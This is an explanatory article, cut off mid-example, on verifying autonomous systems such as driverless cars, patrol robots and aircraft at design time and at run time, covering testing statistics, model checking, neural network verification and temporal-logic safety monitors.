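# Verifying autonomous systems at design time and at run time, and keeping them safe when their performance is uncertain

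## What is the difference between verifying a system at design time and at run time?

An autonomous system is a machine or program, such as a driverless car or a robot that patrols a nuclear store, that chooses its own actions in situations nobody scripted. Verification means showing that such a system meets its stated requirements. Design-time verification uses proof, analysis or test before the system enters service. Run-time verification uses a component called a monitor to compare the running system's behaviour with a stated requirement. A monitor with a means of intervening, such as an emergency brake or a simpler controller that takes over, provides run-time assurance.

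The two kinds of verification differ in what they cover. A design-time proof covers every behaviour of a model. A run-time check covers a single behaviour, the one under way, but it is a behaviour of the real machine in its real surroundings. The computer scientist John Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, writes a design-time result as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Here S is the design, R is the requirement, the A's are the assumptions under which the design meets the requirement, and ⊢ stands for "proves". If an assumption turns out to be false in service, the theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to the machine. This happened to a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, on 1 August 2005. The unit that supplies motion data to the autopilot restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty, but the restart procedure assumed that at most one was. The autopilot then responded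 to essentially random inputs, and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions. Rushby points out that monitoring this assumption directly was not feasible, since it is not always possible to tell that a component is faulty.

*IDDMBSE* (2026) proposes a method for engineering trusted autonomous systems that combines proof, testing and monitoring. It combines them because proofs need abstractions that quickly lose fidelity, tests cannot guarantee the absence of faults, and monitoring alone cannot constrain the design. In the scheme of *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), design-time verification produces proved properties and also the monitors and safety constraints that the system will use in operation.

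### The control loop

Most of the systems in this literature are control loops. Sensors measure the state of the machine, for instance its position, speed and battery charge. A controller computes a command from the measurements, and actuators such as motors, brakes or rudders carry it out. The machine and its surroundings respond, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) models a system's motion as ẋ = F(x, u), where x is the current state, u is the current command, and ẋ is how fast the state changes. Design-time analysis uses F. Real systems generally differ from their models, and where the difference is large, guarantees derived from F are no longer valid.

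Run-time assurance adds a component between the controller and the actuators. The component receives the state x and the controller's desired command, u_des, and sends the actuators a command, u_act. If u_des is safe, u_act is the same; otherwise the component changes it as little as possible. The upstream controller, called the primary controller, may be a neural network or a person. When it is a pilot, no design-time check of the aircraft can determine whether the pilot will stay conscious. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

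### Verification, validation, assurance and certification

Hobbs and colleagues sum up verification as the question "Did we build the system right?" For example, if two aircraft flying in formation must stay at least 30 metres apart, verification means showing that they do so in every flight the model allows.

Validation is checking whether a system was the right one to build, and a system can pass verification but fail validation. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the transfer of fuel. The one rated healthier gave correct commands, but a fault kept it from sending them to the pumps. The backup systems stayed off because the computers did not indicate that both had failed. Rushby traces the incident to faulty requirements, so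 checking the computers against their low-level requirements would not have exposed the problem.

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system works as intended. Engineers present it in an assurance case, which has claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. For a robot that patrols a nuclear store, one claim might be that it never enters a known radiation hot spot. The evidence might be an exhaustive computer search of a model of how the robot follows its route, and in the argument, engineers would have to explain why the model is reasonably accurate.

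Certification is an authority's formal judgement that a system meets a set of criteria. According to *Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007), the US Federal Aviation Administration at that time certified only airplanes, engines and propellers, so an operating system could not be certified separately from the airplane that used it. A certifier has to judge both how often the system will fail and how far to trust the process that produced this estimate. For example, a certifier might have 95% confidence that a reactor's protection system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. More testing of the same sort does not necessarily improve both numbers.

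### The points at which engineers can check

Design and operation are the two ends of a longer sequence of stages. Rushby observed that developers increasingly settle a system's final configuration at installation or even while it runs, and that checks could move to those points too. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) adds a further stage for changes made after deployment. Developers learn more at each stage but have less room to change the system, until an update lets them revise the design.

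| Point | What engineers or the system newly know | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Requirements, a model, assumptions about the surroundings | Everything, including the task |
| Integration | The actual components and how they affect one another | Interfaces, choice of components; the architecture only at great cost |
| Loading | The software version and settings on this particular machine | Settings and data; they can repeat or refuse the installation |
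| Start of a mission | Today's route, weather, battery charge and known faults | Route, limits, timing, whether to go at all |
| Operation | The measured state and the surroundings as they are | The next command, the operating mode, the rest of the mission |
| After an update | What changed, and the records from service so far | The changed parts, the monitors' thresholds, the evidence |

Some dependencies appear only when components are integrated. For example, a jet engine must not deliver more than idle thrust while the doors of its thrust reverser are unlatched, because the thrust could blow them off. The engine controller and the reverser controller therefore need a signal between them. Rushby uses this case to show why examining the software alone is insufficient, since the need for the signal comes from the physical machine.

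Errors in loading software or data onto a system can be fatal, even though loading seems like a clerical step. On 9 May 2015, an Airbus A400M military transport crashed outside Seville on a test flight after three of its four engines froze, killing four of the six people aboard. Vanian (2015) reported in Fortune that the engine software had no known bugs. Each engine's computer also needed calibration data unique to that engine, and The Irish Times' *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data* reported that investigators initially suspected someone had accidentally wiped those files on three engines while installing the software. According to Reuters, a confidential report by Spanish military investigators later confirmed the data loss. The engine-makers had told Airbus and the European regulator in October 2014 that installation errors could cause such a loss, but the pilots had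 no warning until the engines failed. In principle, a check on the ground that the files were present would have been enough to catch the problem.

The load-time check is also easier, at least in one respect, because it has to cover only one version of the configuration data. Designers have to allow for many possible versions, and in 2007 the data for an airplane's shared computers could run to 50,000 lines.

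Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate the later stages with a small wheeled robot that visits four points in a nuclear storage facility in a fixed order, measures the radiation at each, and must keep out of restricted zones. Designers can set two radiation thresholds and a minimum battery charge, and prove that the control logic respects them. Before a patrol, the operators know the actual charge and have the latest map of hot spots. The robot has a dose reading only during the patrol. It slows down if the reading passes the first threshold, and stops and waits for retrieval if the reading passes the second.

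A software update may leave a robot's assurance case out of date. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose sorting the case's claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and renewing the evidence only for the invalid and uncertain ones, by proof, simulation or manual review. Cost and safety importance would decide the order. They have so far implemented only the design-time part of their framework, so it has yet to reduce repeated work in practice.

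### Three sources of uncertainty

How much a run-time check adds depends on what was uncertain to begin with. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023), two researchers at the car supplier Bosch, explain three sources of uncertainty using an imaginary universe with two planets.

Suppose an observer records only how often each of two planets appears in each region of space. The resulting model can give only the probability that a planet is in a particular region at this moment. This random variation is called aleatory uncertainty. If the observer instead uses Newton's laws and treats each planet as a point, the predictions will be somewhat off because the planets are lumpy. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from an inaccurate model, and a better map of the lumps would reduce it. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) gives a more everyday example, a car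 whose mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. If a third planet turns up, both models fail, and refining their numbers would not have helped because neither allowed for another planet. Gansch and Adee call this ontological uncertainty, and it covers situations nobody foresaw.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that the line between random and reducible uncertainty depends on where the modeller chooses to stop refining the model. For example, a designer who has only yearly wind statistics has to treat gusts as random, but one who installs a wind sensor can partly predict them.

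The division is still useful because the remedies differ. Designers can describe random variation with probabilities and leave a margin for it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which classifies the doubts that can undermine an assurance case, recommends much the same. More data reduces model error, and some of that data arrives only in operation, when the car's mass can be estimated from how it responds to the accelerator. For the unforeseen, Gansch and Adee recommend restricting the conditions in which the system operates, then monitoring it in the field so that its developers can correct it. They doubt that built-in safeguards can help much here, since designers can only build in what they know.

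Rushby is more hopeful and holds that run-time monitoring is most useful in unanticipated circumstances. The two positions are closer than they seem, because although nobody can write a monitor for an unforeseen cause, a monitor for its consequence may still work. For example, a low-fuel limit on the tank that feeds an engine applies no matter why the pumps stopped. Such a monitor helps only if the consequence is measurable and leaves time to act.

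### How part of the checking moved to run time

The best-known early design for run-time assurance was first proposed to solve a problem with software updates. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could halt everything. The usual protection, having several computers vote on each output, made the problem worse because of what they called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

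The Simplex architecture let new software run on live inputs, with its output monitored but unused, until it stabilized. The new software took control only after that, and a trusted controller could stand by in case it malfunctioned. In a demonstration with an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller balances it, audience members could insert any bug they liked into the control software, and the control never got worse than before. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process in *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*.

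Rushby's two papers extended the idea from engineering to certification. The 2007 paper proposed that some of the calculations behind a certificate could happen "just in time", when the system is loaded or running. Only automated calculations could be moved in this way, not human judgements. If a program must use a critical resource in a certain order, for example, engineers can either prove in advance that it always does or generate a monitor that blocks any step out of order. Rushby suggested that the later check could be more credible, because an analyst at design time must anticipate all possible future states, whereas a running system need consider only those it can reach from its current state, perhaps only a short way ahead.

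Run-time verification would still leave much to do at design time. Where components publish models of their own behaviour for others to rely on, someone has to show in advance that the models match the components, agree with one another, and together satisfy the safety claims. The 2008 paper states explicitly that run-time methods should not replace design-time methods. Rushby expected violated assumptions to be the primary source of failure in certified software, and proposed using the assurance case to identify what to monitor.

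He also recorded a case where a run-time safeguard did harm. In May 1997, the displays of an American Airlines Airbus A300 went blank while the pilots were trying to recover from a roll of more than 40 degrees per second. Built-in checks had treated the roll rate as implausible, although it was real, and triggered a reset.

By 2015 the argument had reached government planning, in the US Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015) for testing autonomous systems. The strategy gives several reasons why existing methods would not be enough. The number of situations and decisions grows exponentially, so nobody can test them all. Other actors in the surroundings respond to what the system does, and interactions between systems may have unintended consequences. Existing automation also relied on a human operator as "the ultimate monitor, kill switch, and recovery mechanism",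 which would stop being feasible or safe as systems made more decisions themselves and operated with only intermittent contact.

The fourth of the strategy's five goals, run-time behaviour prediction and recovery, was the response. A run-time mechanism would provably keep the system within allowable and recoverable behaviour, shifting the burden of analysis from the complex system to this simpler part. The Department of Defense acknowledged that fielding a system without exhaustive testing might seem disconcerting, but noted that current software is not exhaustively tested either. That is a fair answer to a demand for exhaustive testing but a weaker argument for the mechanism, which is itself software that has to be verified in advance, under its own assumptions. The strategy reserved this approach for "the most demanding adaptive and non-deterministic systems". For other systems, it called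 for doing more of the work earlier and completing most testing and evaluation before the assembled system reached the test range.

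## How much can be established before a system is deployed?

The amount of testing a system needs before deployment depends on how rare its failures have to be. For flight controls and driverless cars, the acceptable failure rate is so low that no realistic amount of testing can show that a system meets it. A proof can cover cases that no test would reach, but it applies to the real system only as far as its model matches the machine and its surroundings.

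### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). The higher the rate, the less likely a failure-free run becomes, and its probability falls to 5% when

e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n hours without a failure, engineers can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n per hour. For example, 3,000 failure-free hours show, at that confidence, a rate of at most about one failure per 1,000 hours. Showing a rate of at most one failure per billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

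The calculation assumes that the tests present the same mix of situations as real service, that testers notice every failure, and that the system stays the same. If developers change the software, they strictly speaking have a new system and must start counting again.

Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, explained why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A program is either correct or incorrect, but the inputs it receives from the outside world are unpredictable. If each input has a probability p of triggering a failure, and K inputs arrive per hour, the program fails at a rate of about Kp per hour.

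Life-critical systems are usually required to have a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. If a system just meets the one-in-a-billion target on ten-hour missions, testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and developers of such expensive systems can rarely test more than ten.

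One possible shortcut is to extrapolate from the bugs already fixed. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs for a program receiving ten inputs per second to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

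Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and combine their outputs by vote. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million, and one input arrives per second. If the versions fail independently, the combined system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the probability of failure within an hour could be as high as 1%. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli add that, for such systems, an experiment can refute independence but cannot confirm it. If coincident failures occurred once in ten million hours, a team could test for 100 years and most likely see none.

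Testing is much more informative for systems that rarely have to act. About 30,000 failure-free demands are enough to support the claim that a reactor's protection system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, and engineers can simulate these demands much faster than they would arise in the plant. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that engineers who only follow a standard when they could quantify reliability may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

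### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same statistics to miles instead of hours. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing three by this rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

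A real fleet will sometimes have fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far it would have to drive to estimate its death rate. An estimate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers.

| What the driving should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
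|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| The rate is 20% lower than this (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Smaller improvements take more miles to demonstrate. Showing a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the same fleet.

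Ten years later, one company has nearly covered the distance in the table's first cell. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), covered roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers.

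This is good evidence about injuries, but not yet about deaths. At the national rate in the RAND report, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a precise comparison. The cars also keep to pre-mapped urban roads, as Quartz (2026) notes, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. Most importantly for verification before deployment, Waymo collected this data after it had released the cars. The company relies on a safety case, its name for an assurance case, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and later uses the data to check that judgement.

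### What simulation adds

Simulation lets engineers test faster than real time, on many computers at once, and in situations that would be dangerous on a road. With scenario-based testing, they can concentrate on difficult situations instead of waiting for them to occur.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in every 100,000 miles. After 3,000 simulated cut-ins without a collision, the 3/n rule gives a collision probability of at most one in 1,000 per cut-in. Multiplying this by the cut-in rate gives at most one such collision in 100 million miles. The car would have to drive 300 million miles to meet 3,000 cut-ins on the road.

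This saving is real only if the estimate of how often cut-ins occur is right, the simulated cut-ins have the same mix of speeds, distances and weather as real ones, and the simulated sensors, tyres and drivers behave realistically. Even then, the result covers only cut-ins. Testing more of them doesn't show how the vehicle would handle a hazard nobody thought to include, such as a mattress falling off a lorry.

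Even a simple simulator can be useful. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test. However, the researchers already knew about those bugs, and reproducing a known bug is easier than finding an unknown one.

Better simulators and laboratory testbeds narrow the gap between test conditions and real ones, but engineers then have to validate the testbed. Brat and Jonsson, in *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration*, conclude that field tests are unavoidable for checking assumptions about physical behaviour. For a Mars rover, even a field test only approximates mission conditions.

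### Three ways to prove a requirement

Model checking starts with a model that describes the system as a set of states and the possible steps between them. Engineers write a requirement in logic, such as that a patrol robot never enters a restricted zone. A program called a model checker then explores every state the model can reach. It either confirms that the model meets the requirement or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that ends in a violation, which helps engineers find the fault.

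The main limit is the number of states. A model with 30 yes-or-no variables has over a billion combinations, and each additional variable doubles the total. When NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers were new, Brat and Jonsson reported that tools that check program code directly could handle a few thousand lines. That was enough for a wheel controller but not for the planner that decides what a rover does next.

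Engineers can reduce the problem by leaving out details that do not affect the requirement. They can also check each component separately by making assumptions about how the others behave, and then prove that those assumptions hold. This works well when components have few, clearly defined connections.

Theorem proving can handle infinitely many states. It takes a mathematical description of the system, its assumptions and the requirement, and produces a proof that a computer can check step by step. For example, a car travelling at speed v, with brakes that slow it by at least b, needs a distance of at most v²/(2b) to stop before an obstacle. This is 40 metres if v is 20 metres per second and b is 5 metres per second squared. The car's controller brakes whenever waiting until its next decision would leave too little room to stop. If the car starts with enough room, and each decision preserves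 enough room for the next, the proof shows that it never hits the obstacle, whatever the speed, distance or length of the trip.

The labour of finding proofs has traditionally limited theorem proving. Software can do more of this search, but people still have to choose the assumptions and state the requirement correctly. A failed search is also less helpful than a model checker's counterexample, because the requirement may be false or the proof may only be hard to find.

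For reachability analysis, engineers supply a system's equations of motion, a set of possible starting states, bounds on disturbances such as wind, and a period of time. The analysis calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach in that period. If this set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for that long.

Suppose a car starts somewhere in the first metre of a road at 19 to 21 metres per second, and wind and slope can change its speed by up to one metre per second every second. After two seconds it must be between 36 and 45 metres along the road, so it cannot yet have reached a pedestrian crossing at 50 metres. After ten seconds the range is 140 to 261 metres, which is much less useful. Some systems therefore recalculate the range on board from fresh measurements.

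The calculation grows rapidly with the number of state variables. An aircraft's position and velocity take six numbers, and a grid with 100 values for each would have a trillion points. Faster methods enclose the reachable states in simple shapes, such as boxes, but the shapes also contain states that the aircraft cannot reach. The analysis may then fail to rule out an impossible collision. Engineers usually accept this error because missing a possible collision would invalidate the proof.

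### What a proof about a neural network covers

Many autonomous systems contain neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by an engineer. A neural network verifier checks whether a trained network's outputs meet a given condition for every input in a given set. The set might be all the images that differ from one photograph of a stop sign by at most 1% in the brightness of each pixel, and the condition might be that the network labels them all "stop sign". Luckcuck describes a key property of this kind, that the network should classify two inputs the same way if they look identical to a person.

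There are far too many such images to test one by one, so the verifier calculates upper and lower bounds on the values in each layer of the network. If the bounds on the final layer satisfy the condition, the condition holds for every image in the set. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the verifier splits the problem into cases. In a common type of network, each unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so there are two cases per unit and up to 2ⁿ for n units. The verifier ends with a proof or a counterexample, or it runs out of time.

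Developers compare these tools in an annual competition. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, and they had to choose their tools' settings before they saw the final test sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The latest round took place in Lisbon in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes its goal as an objective comparison of scalability and speed. The competition therefore measures how well tools answer precise questions about networks, but not whether those are the right questions for a vehicle.

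Safety requirements are hard to verify because they concern objects and distances, while the network receives pixels. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". To verify this, engineers have to consider how the car perceives a pedestrian, decides what to do, and carries out the decision. Nobody has a mathematical definition of all the images that show a pedestrian, so a verifier can only check sets of images around particular examples. Rain on the lens may produce an image outside all of those sets.

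Even a perfect result for those images would not cover the rest of the control loop. A small error in estimating position affects the steering, which changes what the camera sees next, and errors can build up over many cycles. A proof that the network's answer stays the same also does not rule out that the answer is consistently wrong. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* treats a proof about a network as useful in practice only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system. It reports severe difficulties in scaling formal verification to the largest networks, such as those that process both images and language, and in specifying what to verify for them.

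### How a correct proof can fail in use

A cruise-control example in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) shows that model checkers can miss failures even when a system has no neural network. The cruise control receives four yes-or-no facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. A model checker can try all 16 combinations at every step.

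To reduce the work, the designers might assume that nobody brakes and accelerates at the same time. This leaves 12 combinations per step and, over ten steps, cuts the number of possible input sequences from about 1.1 trillion to about 62 billion.

Suppose the software has a bug that makes it crash when the driver presses both pedals. The model checker never tries this combination, so it correctly reports that the software meets its requirements in the model, but the software still crashes when a real driver presses both pedals.

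Restoring the four missing combinations would expose this bug but make the search longer. The model would still leave out other conditions, such as worn brakes, because it has only four facts. The cruise control also depends on other software to turn sensor readings into the fact "safe to accelerate". The proof shows that the cruise control never deliberately chooses an action it takes to be unsafe, but the sensor reading behind that judgement may be wrong.

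Ferrando and colleagues propose writing the assumptions in a form that both the model checker and a run-time monitor can use. If the monitor detects both pedals pressed during trials, the designers can correct the model and repeat the proof before deployment.

### Is correctness at design time out of reach?

Some researchers think the gap between models and the world is too wide for this kind of correction to close. Sifakis and Harel (2022) argue in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* that engineers cannot realistically establish the safety of a whole autonomous system at the design stage. Sifakis knows formal verification well and shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on model checking.

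An autonomous car is harder to verify than a lift or a thermostat because it has to interpret ambiguous sensor data, build a picture of surroundings it can only partly observe, and choose between goals that may conflict. It also has to plan its actions in time and sometimes deal with situations that nobody foresaw, while the number of vehicles and people around it keeps changing.

Traditional safety engineering tries, during design, to list every cause of danger and provide a countermeasure for each. Sifakis and Harel argue that nobody can complete this list for the surroundings in which autonomous systems operate. Systems that rely entirely on machine learning avoid the need for a list, but no rigorous method exists for validating them. Sifakis and Harel therefore see run-time assurance as a promising replacement for countermeasures fixed in advance, and simulation and testing as the only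 feasible way to assess the whole system.

Their argument is convincing about whole systems but does not rule out proofs about parts. They recommend a hybrid design that combines learned components with components built from explicit models, and properties of the model-based components can be proved. They also acknowledge that their reliance on testing has a weakness, because existing test methods depend on models to define adequate coverage and autonomous systems still lack suitable criteria for success.

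Moving the safeguard to run time does not remove the need for design-time proof either. Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor may detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but cannot by itself determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid certain roads or stop altogether. Someone has to choose the right response in advance and verify it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* also requires the backup controller to be verified.

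An emergency brake requires a proof that the car can still stop from every state in which the monitor might hand over control. This is much easier than verifying the whole car, because the proof does not need to cover how the primary controller chooses its route. However, the proof depends on the road surface. On ice that halves the braking force, the car in the earlier example needs 80 metres to stop instead of 40, so a monitor set for a dry road would act too late.

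A safeguard can also make testing more manageable. Suppose the primary controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the target is one accident in a billion hours. The monitor and the backup controller must then correct all but one in 100,000 of those errors. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 300,000 failure-free trials, which a simulator can run, instead of three billion failure-free hours. But the trials have to reproduce the conditions in which the primary controller makes its errors. If heavy rain blinds both the camera that guides the car and the one that the monitor relies on, the controller and the monitor will tend to fail together, much as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did.

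## How can a running system check the assumptions behind its proof?

Many safety proofs show that a system meets a guarantee, such as no collisions, if its surroundings satisfy an assumption, such as a top speed for nearby people. If the assumption fails in service, the proof no longer applies. Engineers can therefore write the assumption in a form that a monitor can check against sensor readings, so that an alarm sounds when the assumption fails, ideally before anything goes wrong.

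Aniculaesei, Arnsberger and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, did this for a simulated delivery robot that must never collide with anything while it is moving. The robot brakes or changes lane when its distance to an oncoming obstacle falls to

d = v_robot · t + v_max · t + b

Here t is the robot's braking time, v_max is the highest speed it assumes for obstacles, and b is a small buffer. A model checker confirmed that the robot stops in time as long as no obstacle exceeds v_max. If v_max is 0.2 metres per second and the robot takes two seconds to brake, it leaves 0.4 metres for the obstacle's movement, but an obstacle travelling at 0.25 metres per second covers 0.5 metres in that time. The monitor compares observed speeds with v_max and makes the robot enter a safe state if an obstacle is too fast. The monitor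 works best when the robot detects the fast obstacle from far away. If someone breaks into a run right in front of the robot, it may not have room to brake.

A monitor that checks only for collisions would miss a broken assumption until it was too late. In *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems*, Aniculaesei (2024) points out that such hazards arise without any fault in the system, and that monitors that check its requirements cannot detect a broken assumption that nobody has written down. For example, if an obstacle moves faster than assumed but happens to miss the robot, the system still meets its requirement, yet the next obstacle may hit. Aniculaesei applied the method to a robot on a hospital ward and to software that estimates a car's speed, where one of the monitors checks the error in the GPS data.

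Assumptions also reduce the computation needed for a proof. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis reports that the model checker explored 4,906 states in 32 minutes for the cruise control described in the previous section, without assumptions about the driver. Adding the assumptions that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once reduced this to 1,677 states and 8 minutes.

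The researchers then removed the feature that overrides a driver who accelerates dangerously. The program was now faulty, but it still passed the proof because the assumption excluded such drivers. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, the monitor detected the broken assumption.

### From a requirement to a verdict

Engineers usually write what a monitor should check in temporal logic, which adds words about time to "and", "or" and "not". The most common are "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". For example, the requirement that a patrol robot must not move until its radiation sensor is ready becomes

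(not moving) until ready

This formula also requires the sensor to become ready at some point.

A program compiles the formula into a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The automaton reads the trace, the sequence of observations from the running system, and gives a verdict after each observation. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines three verdicts: true if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the requirement, false if every continuation violates it, and undecided otherwise.

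The monitor for the robot's requirement needs only three states, one for each verdict. It starts in the undecided state and stays there while the robot is still and the sensor is not ready. It switches to "true" once the sensor is ready, or to "false" if the robot moves first.

| Cycle | Sensor ready? | Robot moving? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Undecided |
| 2 | No | No | Undecided |
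| 3 | Yes | No | True |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | True |

If the robot had moved in cycle 2, the verdict would have become false and stayed false, even if the sensor had become ready a moment later. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) explains that the automaton can never leave a state with a final verdict, because no later event can undo the violation or the success.

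To build the automaton, the compiler constructs one automaton for the formula and another for its negation, and works out which of the two could still accept a continuation of the trace. According to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025), the monitor's size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. With a bound of 2^(2ⁿ), a formula of length 5 could need over four billion states. Many practical requirements, including the robot's, need far fewer. Most of the computation happens before deployment, and during operation the monitor only has to look up its next state.

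### Requirements that no finite trace can decide

A monitor only has a finite trace, which is never enough to decide some requirements. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the example of a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often. A monitor could never reach a verdict on this requirement, because at any point the drone might go on to make infinitely many more visits or none.

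| Requirement | Can a finite trace confirm it? | Can a finite trace refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never enters a restricted zone | No | Yes |
| The robot eventually reaches its charger | Yes | No |
| The robot reaches its charger within ten minutes | Yes | Yes |
| The drone visits its destination infinitely often | No | No |

A requirement is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still lead to a final verdict. Engineers can often make a requirement monitorable by adding a deadline. "The robot answers every call eventually" is not monitorable, but "the robot answers every call within ten seconds" is, because a single late answer violates it.

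The cruise control shows why it can be better to monitor an assumption than the guarantee. Dennis's team proved that once the car has judged the road safe, it will always eventually either judge the road safe again or brake. No finite trace can confirm or refute this, but a single moment with both pedals pressed refutes the assumption behind the proof. Model checking can therefore be used to prove the guarantee, and a monitor can check the assumption while the car is running.

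### A margin instead of yes or no

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a robot that breaks its safety limit by two centimetres from one that breaks it by two metres. Signal temporal logic, which works with measured quantities and time limits, defines a margin, usually called robustness. If the robot must stay at least 2 metres from people and its distance is d, its margin at that moment is d − 2. For "always" and "and", the overall margin is the smallest of the individual margins, and for "eventually" and "or" it is the largest. "Not" reverses the sign.

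Suppose the robot measures distances of 5.0, 3.1 and 2.4 metres. The individual margins are 3.0, 1.1 and 0.4 metres, so the margin so far for "always at least 2 metres away" is the smallest of these, 0.4 metres. A fourth reading of 1.8 metres would reduce it to −0.2 metres, and the negative sign indicates a violation. The shrinking margin gives a warning before the violation, which a yes-or-no verdict could not. The margin also shows how much sensor error the verdict can tolerate. After the third reading, errors of less than 0.4 metres could not have changed the result.

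*RTAMT* (2025) describes a tool for monitors of this kind, intended for robots and other physical systems. Margins are harder to interpret when a requirement combines different quantities. If an aircraft is 1 metre from the edge of a taxiway and 5 degrees from its heading limit, the smaller number is not necessarily the more urgent one, so engineers have to choose a common scale before comparing them.

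### Deriving the test from the proved model

A speed limit for obstacles is an explicit assumption, but many others are hidden in a model's equations. For example, the equations may set a valve's flow equal to the flow its controller requested. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the conditions to monitor from the proved model, so engineers do not have to find each assumption by hand.

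Their running example is a water tank that must never overflow. A controller measures the water level x, chooses a flow f into or out of the tank, and runs again within ε seconds. In the model, it may choose any flow that satisfies

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

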